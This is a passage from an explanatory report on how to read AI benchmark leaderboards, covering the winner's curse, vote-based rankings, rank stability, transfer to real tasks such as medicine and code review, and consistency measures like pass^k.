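Z is 1 if only A gets the question right, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, however often anyone checks. Reaching 20 units is therefore evidence, at the 5% level, that A is better.

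The best fraction to stake depends on the unknown gap, so the method averages the results of five gamblers who stake between 3% and 50%. In the firm's results, A alone solved 55 tasks and B alone solved 40. The gamblers would finish with about 1.8 units on average, far short of 20.

To rank more than two models, the method bets on every pair in both directions and tests every possible order of the models, including orders with ties. Each order implies that certain bets should fail. When the average wealth from those bets reaches 20 units, the method permanently discards that order. A model's rank set is every rank it holds in the remaining orders. Three models have 13 possible orders and eight have 545,835, so longer lists need a faster calculation.

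Khosravi and Huo tested this on results from 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Halfway through the questions, the method had settled the order of half of the 190 pairs among the top 20 models on MMLU, but none on the science test ARC-Challenge. By the end, it had settled 99% of the pairs that truly differed on MMLU and 82% on ARC-Challenge. These final figures are less impressive than they look, because they concern the order on each benchmark's exact questions, which anyone can read from the scores once the models have answered them all.

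Broader claims needed much less testing. The method needed 6.2% of the full evaluation to determine which of the 395 models were in the top three on MMLU, because most models were far from third place.

### Why the top score is probably too high

A model usually tops a leaderboard through both ability and luck, so its score is likely to overstate its ability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

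Suppose ten equally good models would each score 70% in the long run, and each measured score has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the largest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the leader's expected score is 70 + 1.54 × 1.5 = 72.3%. The expected score is about 71.5% for the runner-up and 67.7% for the last model. The leaderboard would show a leader almost a point ahead and a spread of more than 4 points, even though the models are equally good. On a new test, the leader's expected score would be 70%, and it would have a one in ten chance of coming first again.

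The more models there are, the larger the effect:

| Equally good models | Expected excess in the top score (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 3.8 |

Real leaderboards usually have less inflation than this, for two reasons. First, models that answer the same questions share some of their luck, and shared luck doesn't help any of them beat the others. If the errors of the ten models had a correlation of 0.55, as A's and B's did, the expected excess would fall from 2.3 to about 1.5 points. Second, the models are rarely equally good. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that differences in ability can only reduce the inflation, since a better model needs less luck to win.

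Xu and colleagues estimated the inflation by measuring how far the winner of each random draw of tasks scored above its own result on the full benchmark. They averaged this over the draws, then scaled the average down because the full benchmark has less noise. The correction lowered the score of the SWE-bench Verified leaders by 0.9 points, from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest corrections were for benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

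They tested the correction by choosing a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it again on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for leaked answers or luck in a single run, and it can overcorrect when the true gaps between models are about as large as the noise.

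A model with an inflated score can still be the right choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, separates the error in the winner's estimated value from the loss caused by choosing the wrong winner. If the scores are about equally precise, the leader is still the best guess at the best model. The inflation matters when the firm compares the leader with something outside the list, such as its current software or a minimum standard. If A has the highest score of ten close models, using its 71.0% to estimate the gain from switching probably overstates that gain.

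### Leaderboards built from votes

On Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one or for a tie. The site has no answer key, so it has to work out each model's strength from its wins and losses. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength θᵢ and assumes that:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The site chooses the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. A win over a strong opponent therefore raises a model's rating more than a win over a weak one. Each tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Only differences between strengths matter, so the site fixes one reference model's rating and sets the others relative to it. The scale is like the one used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

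Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested how much a leaderboard's order depends on individual votes. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings. In one set of Chatbot Arena data, removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed which model ranked first.

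The finding concerns the two most damaging votes the researchers could find. Removing two votes at random would rarely have the same effect. The result mostly shows that the top two models were almost level, which a rank set would also have shown. Larger leads took more votes to overturn. The ranking on MT-Bench, which used expert voters and carefully written prompts, was notably more robust. Rankings based on human votes and on LLM judges were about equally sensitive. Deliberate manipulation is a separate danger, and Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a few hundred added votes could change the top of the list.

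### Private testing of many variants

Developers can also create a winner's curse before a model appears on the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and submit only the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In the researchers' simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered their own variants on the real site and found that several entries could give an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

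Luck alone would probably not produce a gain as large as 100 points. If ten identical variants each received 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents with known ratings, each rating would have a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of the ten would be about 10 points too high. Luck would add 100 points only if each variant had received about 30 votes. Most of a gain that large would have to come from voters really liking some variants more than others.

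LMArena disputed the paper, calling the simulation flawed. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models was public and that it published scores only for the models companies released. That rule stops a company from advertising the score of a version nobody can use. If the released model's rating also comes only from new votes, luck in the private tests doesn't affect it. But a company that tries ten versions still has a better chance of finding one that voters like than a rival that tries one. The resulting lead reflects a real preference among Chatbot Arena's voters, but that preference may matter little to a firm whose customers want correct answers about refunds.

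### Rankings that held up when repeated

Several research teams have repeated their rankings with new runs or new tasks, and much of the order usually stayed the same. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), 15 models each ran a simulated import-export shop ten times and were ranked by final net worth. The researchers split each model's ten runs into two random groups of five, ranked the models on each group, and repeated this 50,000 times. The two rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.898, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The same three models led both rankings in 98.7% of the splits.

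The order within that group was much less certain. The top three models averaged $188,488, $168,867 and $164,204. The first model's 95% interval, $140,816 to $236,160, includes both of the other averages. The fourth model was well behind the third, at $125,952.

The stability also depended on repeated runs. Pan and colleagues define the reliability of one run, r, as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. For an average over k runs, it becomes:

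reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r at 0.626, the reliability was 0.893 for five runs and 0.944 for ten. A leaderboard based on one run of each model would have been much less reliable. All the runs took place in the same simulated market, so the test doesn't show whether the order would hold in a different market.

New tasks are a harder test of a ranking's stability than new runs of the same tasks. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, some at two levels of reasoning effort, on 160 public and 80 private tasks. The public and private rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.87, so about 6% of pairs changed order. On tasks that both entries in a pair could solve alone, the higher-ranked entry won 294 of 300 comparisons. Only 79% of individual tests gave the same verdict in all three repeats, but overall scores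 from different repeats correlated at 0.98 or higher.

The scores of the leading models at their default settings show what changed and what didn't:

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78.7 | 72.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75.9 | 71.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.2 | 66.4 |

The same four models led on both sets of tasks, about 5 points ahead of the fifth, but the top model changed and Claude Opus 5.5 moved from fourth to second. Tau is high largely because scores across all the models ranged widely, from about 19 points to 82. It would be far lower for the top four alone.

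Shortening a test has a similar effect. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, cut 15 benchmarks to about 35% of their questions, and the model rankings still had an average tau of 0.93 with those from the full versions. That figure is inflated because the full versions include the short versions' questions. When the researchers drew repeated samples of questions and compared the resulting rankings with each other, the average tau was 0.69, so about 15% of pairs were in a different order. In the overall averages, the top model stayed first on the short version, but the second, third and fourth models, whose full scores were within 1.2 points of each other, all changed places.

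Ayyagari's re-runs of the main LLM judge, described earlier, gave similar results. The leading group on Arena-Hard stayed the same, and the models that changed places were nearly tied.

### Large gaps, leading groups and neighbouring places

The size of a gap largely determines whether two models will keep their order. Suppose a lead has the same standard error as A's over B, 1.94 points, and that before the test there was no reason to expect either model to be ahead. The chance that a second test of 500 new tasks would reverse the order is then:

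| Lead on the first test (points) | Chance that a second test reverses it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

A's 3-point lead over B would therefore reverse about one time in seven. For adjacent models that are one task apart, as is typical near the top of SWE-bench Verified, the chance is about 46%. The true chance of a reversal is higher than in the table when the leader is picked from many close models, because its lead is partly a result of that selection.

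When there is a clear gap below the leading group, claiming that a model belongs to the group is safer than claiming an exact place for it, because the group's members can change places without making the claim false. Where scores decline in small steps, as on SWE-bench Verified, it is uncertain where the group ends, and its size depends on how much confidence the analyst requires.

The support firm could use a leaderboard to draw up a shortlist and to rule out models that are far behind. If the rank sets of the first- and third-place models overlap, the firm has little reason to pay more for the first. These results apply only to new tasks of the same kind, so even a secure place among the leaders may not carry over to different work.

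## Whether a result carries over to other tasks and to real work

The support firm wants to use A's lead on 500 benchmark tasks to predict which model will resolve more of its tickets. The tickets differ from the benchmark in three ways: the questions are new, the type of task is different, and customers write the messages and act on the answers. The lead could hold under one of these changes but not under another.

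Whether a benchmark result carries over to other tasks and to real work is a question of external validity. Researchers often study it by measuring predictive validity, which is how well scores or ranks on a benchmark predict results elsewhere. They usually measure this with the correlation between two rankings of the same models. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so it doesn't show how far their scores drop from one setting to the other.

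### Fresh questions of the same kind

ImageNet tests whether a program can name the main object in a photograph. By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years adjusting their models to do well on the same test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether the scores would hold on new images. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and paying online workers to pick out the correctly labelled ones. They then used 10,000 of the new images to test models from a decade of research.

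Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, of which chance could explain about one. The order of the models hardly changed, and the new scores closely followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, a model that scored 80% on the old images would score 68.6% on the new ones, and a model that scored 77% would score 65.3%. Both lose more than 11 points, but the gap between them grows from 3 points to 3.3.

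Scores probably fell just because the new images were a little harder. If years of adjustment had fitted the models too closely to the old images, the later models should have lost the most accuracy, but the line shows that they lost slightly less than the earlier ones. Recht and colleagues could also restore almost all of the lost accuracy by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images.

Even in this study, the top places changed. The original leader, at 82.9%, came third on the new images, and the model originally in fourth place, at 82.5%, came first. Both scored 72.2% on the new images, to one decimal place. Original scores across all the models ranged from about 21% to 83%, and with a spread that wide, most of the ranking will stay the same when the questions change.

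Rankings are less likely to hold on a new test among current language models, whose leading scores are often much closer together. Image models of that period were mostly trained on ImageNet's training images, whereas each language-model developer chooses its own data, and Koyejo warns that training some models more heavily towards a test can change their order. If some models were also trained on leaked questions, they lose that advantage on a new test, and their scores fall further than the rest.

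### Different tasks in the same field

A contest for AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment, such as chillers, shows what can happen when the tasks change too. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, report that 149 teams registered, 24 scored above zero and 11 completed both tracks. In the planning track, teams rewrote the instructions that turn a request into a plan. In the execution track, they changed the software that carries out the plan. Every team had to use the same language model, Llama 3 70B, so the contest compared only the software around the model.

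Teams developed their entries on 11 public tasks. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden tasks about types of equipment that the public tasks hadn't covered.

| Track | Teams | Average public score | Average hidden score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 54.0 | 42.7 | 0.69 |
| Execution | 13 | 54.6 | 53.2 | −0.13 |

The average planning score fell by 11.3 points from the public tasks to the hidden ones, but much of the teams' ranking stayed the same. Part of the fall was probably the winner's curse, because a team could submit up to 50 times and the organisers kept its best public result. In execution, the average barely changed, but the public ranking did not predict the hidden one. The team that ranked first in public solved 8 of the public tasks and 5 of the hidden ones, while two teams that had each solved 5 public tasks solved 7 hidden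 ones.

The execution result is very uncertain. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, give it a 95% interval of roughly −0.64 to 0.45 and call it only suggestive. The tests were also very short. One task was worth 9 points, and the 13 execution teams had only five different public scores between them. Unreliable scores weaken a correlation even when the underlying ability carries over:

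measured correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If each set of 11 tasks had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.4, which is inside the interval. So the teams' skill at execution may have carried over quite well, but the tests were too short to detect it. Anyone who chose a system from the public execution table would have chosen badly whether or not that skill carried over.

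*Beyond Static Leaderboards* also cites larger drops in score from PHMForge, a benchmark about predicting equipment faults. The pass rate was 84.1% on tasks about bearings and 42.7% on tasks in the same format about motors. Phrasing requests vaguely, as a machine operator might, lowered the pass rate from 80.6% to 48.6%. These drops matter to anyone who relies on the score itself, but they don't show that a different system would have scored highest, because motors and vague requests may be harder for every system.

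### A proposal to rank by predictive validity

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues argue that leaderboards should rank systems by predictive validity instead of by average score. They would test each ranking in three ways, from the mildest change to the most severe:

1. Hold back some of the benchmark's tasks at random and compare the ranking on those with the ranking on the rest.
2. Rank the systems on all but one type of equipment, then test them on the type left out.
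3. Reword the tasks without changing their meaning, for instance by renaming machines, shifting dates or adding irrelevant details.

A correlation describes a whole ranking, so it can't by itself put one system above another. The researchers therefore propose a separate score for each system:

PV = α · (average score) − β · (spread of its ranks across the three tests) − γ · (spread of its scores across tasks)

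The researchers haven't settled the weights α, β and γ, which matter a great deal. A system that came fifth in every test would have no spread in its ranks. If β were large, it could beat a system that came first twice and fourth once, although nearly every buyer would prefer the one that came first twice. They would choose the weights that best predict results on the second and third tests, which might prevent this, but nobody has done the calculation yet.

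They also say their position would fail if, for example, the old and new rankings correlated at 0.85 or more in at least two of the three tests, or if the top three systems almost always stayed in the top five. They ran no new experiments and acknowledge that they have no data linking any ranking to results in use, such as how often operators overrule a system. As support, they wrongly cite Recht and colleagues as having found that ranks fall on new data. That study found that accuracy fell while the ranks held.

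A leaderboard could publish, next to its scores, how well its past rankings predicted later results on other tasks. A buyer could use that figure without accepting any particular formula for combining averages and spreads.

### From a correlation to a choice between two models

Rank correlations are hard to interpret, but a buyer can convert one into the chance that the higher-ranked of two models is also better elsewhere. If scores on both benchmarks follow bell curves, the calculation has two steps, where ρ is the rank correlation and r is the ordinary correlation:

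1. r = 2 · sin(π · ρ / 6)
2. chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites a 2026 study by Bandel and colleagues, *General Agent Evaluation*, which found rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six agent benchmarks. If scores are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.32 means a 61% chance that two benchmarks rank a pair of agents in the same order, only 11 percentage points better than a coin toss. At 0.85, the chance is 83%.

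These figures are for two models picked at random from the list, which may be far apart. Buyers more often hesitate between models that are close. If one model leads by g standard deviations of the scores on the leaderboard, its chance of also leading on the other benchmark is:

chance = Φ(r · g / √(2(1 − r²)))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets. The table assumes that leaderboard scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. It adds a middle row for a correlation of 0.73, the median Epoch AI found among the benchmarks in its collection.

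| Rank correlation | Two models at random | 3-point lead | 10-point lead | 20-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 61% | 53% | 60% | 69% |
| 0.73 | 77% | 59% | 79% | 94% |
| 0.85 | 83% | 64% | 88% | 99% |

On another 500 tasks of the same kind, A's 3-point lead over B would hold about 86% of the time. On a different benchmark, it would hold only 53% to 64% of the time. For two close models, changing the type of task therefore reduces certainty much more than changing the questions does. A 20-point lead is a good guide to which model will lead on another benchmark, unless the two benchmarks are only weakly correlated.

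The correlation tends to be higher when the tasks are more alike. *AgentVQA* (2026) introduces a benchmark for agents that act on what they see. Its ranking of models correlated at 0.67 with a general test of reasoning about images, 0.59 with GPQA-Diamond and 0.44 with a test about charts. But the ranking on its spatial-planning tasks correlated at 0.895, across 12 models, with the ranking on an interactive test of physical tasks in a simulated world. By the same conversion, two randomly chosen models would keep their order 65% of the time on the chart test and 86% of the time on the interactive one.

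Some of that difference comes from noise, because the comparisons with general tests used only 150 to 250 questions from each, which would have lowered those correlations. Still, a buyer choosing among leaderboards should prefer the one whose tasks most resemble the work, even if it is less famous. The support firm would probably learn more from a benchmark of customer-service conversations than from one about science.

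### One general ability or several

The best evidence that a model's lead on one benchmark carries over to other tasks is that models good at one task tend to be good at most others. Psychologists found the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests more than a century ago, and they call the shared part of those scores the general factor, or *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated models as the test-takers and found that all 28 pairwise correlations among eight benchmarks were positive.

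Epoch AI's figures are similar. The median correlation between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, was 0.68, not far below the median of 0.79 within a category. Two randomly chosen models would therefore rank in the same order on both benchmarks about 75% of the time if the benchmarks came from different categories, and about 80% of the time if they came from the same one. If that held generally, a buyer's choice among good benchmarks would hardly matter.

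Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first component captured about half of the variation, and its weights were all positive and similar in size, as one would expect of a general ability. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they did well at agent tasks and poorly at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude, hence the article's title.

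Combining benchmarks can make use of the general factor. Epoch AI merges 39 benchmarks into a single index. According to the summary in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, this index explained 75% of the variation in the length of task that models could complete, as estimated by the research organisation METR, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. A few single benchmarks did better than the index, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, so their better results may have been luck. A buyer who can't find a benchmark close to the intended work has some reason to use a combined index instead of one famous test.

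However, correlations this high depend partly on which models the researchers include. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. A list that contains both GPT-2 and a 2025 model will show high correlations even if the best current models rank differently on every benchmark. If the correlation is 0.73 across a wide range of models, the same relationship would give about 0.47 among models with half the spread in scores, and about 0.34 among models with a third of the spread. For a buyer choosing among the leading models, the correlation may therefore be closer to the low end of Bandel and colleagues' range, 0.32, than to Epoch AI's median.

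It is also unclear how many separate abilities models have. The *ADELE technical blog* compares a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), another 2023 study that found one, and Epoch AI's analysis, which found two. It attributes the disagreement mainly to changes over time in the models tested and to benchmark sets too narrow to represent the full range of tasks. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the scores look more uniform than they are.

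Epoch AI suggests that the general factor could reflect either a single underlying ability that raises performance on everything, or many unrelated abilities that developers improve together because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

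The two explanations predict different results for tasks that no developer thought about. If there is one underlying ability, a generally stronger model should be better at those tasks too, but if developers improve each ability separately, a high average is poor evidence about them. Developers have good reason to train for customer support because it is a common use, so this is a minor concern for the support firm. A firm that needed a model to interpret eighteenth-century land deeds would have less reason to trust the average.

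Even a strong general factor isn't enough to choose between two closely matched models. If half the variation between models comes from general ability, the other half comes from specific strengths and noise, which account for almost all of the difference between two models with nearly equal general ability. The general factor is therefore a good reason to expect a much stronger model to do better on the firm's tickets, but a weak reason to expect A to beat B.

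### Code that passes its tests but needs more work

Another benchmark may still define success differently from the people who will use the system. SWE-bench Verified counts a bug fix as correct if it passes automatic tests, but a software project accepts a fix only after a maintainer reviews it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, covering 95 tasks and five models. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

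Maintainers can be inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would be adjusted to 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rates were still 24 percentage points lower on average than the automatic pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project.

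Some rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The difference matters to a buyer because an engineer may be able to tidy up a working fix in minutes but must start again on a wrong one. It can also affect the choice of model, since two models with the same pass rate could leave a firm's engineers with different amounts of work. In the study, GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

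METR counted every fix that failed the automatic tests as one the maintainers would reject. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject correct solutions, which casts some doubt on this assumption. But in a small check by METR, the tests wrongly rejected a fix on only one of 27 tasks, and correcting for that barely changed the results. The models also had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally respond to a reviewer's comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code, and it expects better instructions would solve many of the problems.

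The study also found that the models' approval rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their pass rate, which would mean that the benchmark increasingly overstates their usefulness. But this result had a standard error of 5.5 points and mostly disappeared when METR included only models that were the best at their release. The evidence that approval rates are lower than pass rates is much stronger than the evidence that they are rising more slowly.

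Even if a maintainer would accept a model's fix, that doesn't show that the model saves developers time. METR notes that its earlier study found AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down in early 2025, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified unaided. Pass rates don't include the time developers spend checking and correcting a model's work.

### When members of the public ask the questions

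Medicine has the clearest evidence of how much the user matters. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They then had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually an internet search.

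When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The models gave these users no measurable benefit over the control group, which chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

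The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations. When they missed it, the user had often left something out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Even when the models mentioned a relevant condition, many users failed to pick it out. They had to choose among an average of 2.2 suggested conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were correct.

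The usual tests would not have revealed this problem. The researchers tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a popular medical benchmark. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored under 20% on the scenarios.

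Simulated patients were not much better at predicting how real participants would do. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did. Across scenarios, the simulated results were unrelated to the human results for naming conditions and only weakly related for choosing an action. The simulated patients also varied less than real people did. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

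Participants in the trial acted out scenarios instead of describing their own symptoms, and the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024 using models that are now old. Newer models may ask better questions and make fewer wrong suggestions. The researchers expect them to do better on medical benchmarks but say it's unclear whether real users will benefit. The trial therefore can't show how much today's chatbots help patients, but it does show that a model can score almost perfectly on complete, well-written cases without helping the people who use it.

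The support firm faces a milder version of this problem. Customers leave out order numbers, describe the wrong product or ignore the second half of an answer. If the benchmark's 500 tasks state every relevant fact, they don't test whether A or B is better at asking for missing details.

### Simulated cases and real patients

Microsoft AI tested a newer medical system, MAI-DxO, under more realistic conditions than an exam (*Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026). The system starts with limited information about a patient and has to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. Park (2026) reports in the Korean news story *Better Than Doctors* that on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors who could consult textbooks and the internet and 22% for doctors who couldn't. On emergency-department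 cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for doctors.

This is strong evidence that MAI-DxO can work out what to ask and reach a diagnosis, which multiple-choice questions don't test. The comparison with doctors is less informative than it looks. Park cites the news site TechCrunch's criticism that the doctors were general practitioners and internists, while a hospital would normally give such difficult cases to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also points out that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. It left out how doctors would use the system's advice, whether patients would describe their symptoms clearly, and whether a correct diagnosis would lead to better treatment. Microsoft has arranged a study with a Boston hospital to test the system on real patients.

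In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening in *The Lancet* (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read by radiologists with or without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Because the trial measured radiologists and AI working together on real patients, a hospital considering the same arrangement has to make far fewer assumptions than it would with a benchmark score.

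Even this trial left some uncertainty about the outcome that matters most to patients. If AI finds more dangerous cancers early, fewer should be diagnosed between screenings. Such cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results also apply most directly to the system and screening programme tested. A different system would need its own evidence, even if it scored higher on stored scans.

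Studies of real use take so long that their results are often about models people have stopped buying. The Oxford trial appeared 16 months after its last conversation, and the newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Benchmarks can cover a new model within days. A buyer who waited for outcome studies of the latest models would rarely be able to buy one. The older studies are still useful because they reveal problems that may well remain, such as incomplete questions and work that passes a test but needs redoing. The support firm can use them to decide what to look for when it tries A and B on its own tickets.

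## Why average accuracy does not show whether a system is consistent enough

Suppose the support firm tests two systems on its own past tickets, and each answers 70% of them correctly. The steady system always gets the same 70% right. The erratic system has a 30% chance of failing on every ticket. In one run on 500 tickets, both systems would have the same expected score and the same standard error of 2.0 points.

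Consistency is how often a system gives the same outcome on the same task. Averaging five runs would cut the standard error of the erratic system's average to 0.9 points, but the system would still vary as much between attempts, which is a defect for anyone relying on it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice, so two customers with identical claims could get opposite answers.

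### Which failures a firm can send to people

| Result | Steady system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on one attempt | 70% | 70% |
| Correct on all of five attempts | 70% | 17% |
| Correct on at least one of five attempts | 70% | 99.8% |

The 17% is 0.7⁵, and the 99.8% is 1 − 0.3⁵.

If the steady system's failures are all disputed refunds, the firm can send those tickets to its staff. Of 100,000 tickets a month, staff would handle 30,000 and the system would answer the other 70,000 correctly. The erratic system's failures have no common subject, so the firm can't pick them out. If it sent any 30,000 tickets to staff, the system would still get about 21,000 of the remaining 70,000 wrong.

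The erratic system is the better choice when answers are easy to check, because retries can help it but never help the steady system. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can run the erratic system five times and will almost always get a version that passes. Even without a check, taking the most common of five yes-or-no answers would raise its accuracy from 70% to 84%, at five times the running cost.

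### pass@k and pass^k

The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Both are averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where the agent has to be right each time. The paper contrasts such work with writing code, where tests can pick out the successful attempt.

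A tester estimates both from repeated runs. If a task has n runs and c of them succeed, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The estimate of pass^k is therefore the share of possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. With 7 successes in 10 runs, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 8.3%. The tester then averages these estimates over all tasks.

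Raising a task's observed success rate to the fifth power tends to overestimate pass^5, the probability that five runs all succeed. For a task with a true success rate of 70%, pass^5 is 17%, but this simpler method would give an average estimate of 24% when based on ten runs.

Average accuracy alone does not determine pass^k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that each task has its own probability of success, and that the average does not show how those probabilities differ. In one of their examples, an agent has a 20% chance of success on three-quarters of tasks and an 80% chance on the rest. Its average accuracy is 35% and its pass^5 is 8.2%. If it had a 35% chance on every task, its pass^5 would be 0.5%, and if it always solved the same 35% of tasks, its pass^5 would be 35%. For any average accuracy a, pass^k lies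 between aᵏ and a.

Real agents fall between these extremes. In the 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified that Bjarnason and colleagues collected, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%, and the difference means that five attempts at the same task would include both a success and a failure 37% of the time. A stronger model, Devstral-2, solved 63.5% on a single attempt, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so five attempts would have mixed results 27% of the time.

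Agents can be less consistent on harder tasks. *ORAgentBench* (2026) gives agents planning and optimisation problems from operations research. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, run three times in the Claude Code harness, solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once but only one all three times. Of the 32 easy tasks, it solved 18 at least once and 7 all three times.

A buyer should check whether a published score is the best or the average of several attempts. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports both for four attempts on 45 SWE-bench tasks. For one pairing of model and harness, the best-of-four score was 19.4 points higher than the average. A firm that runs each task once should expect results closer to the average.

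### Whether reliability improves with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency: does the agent get the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task?
- Robustness: does it still work when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words the request differently?
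- Predictability: does its stated confidence indicate when it will be right?
- Safety: how often does it break rules, and how much harm follows?

The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. They used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that an earlier audit had found free of errors. Each model attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the requests, changed data formats or made tools fail.

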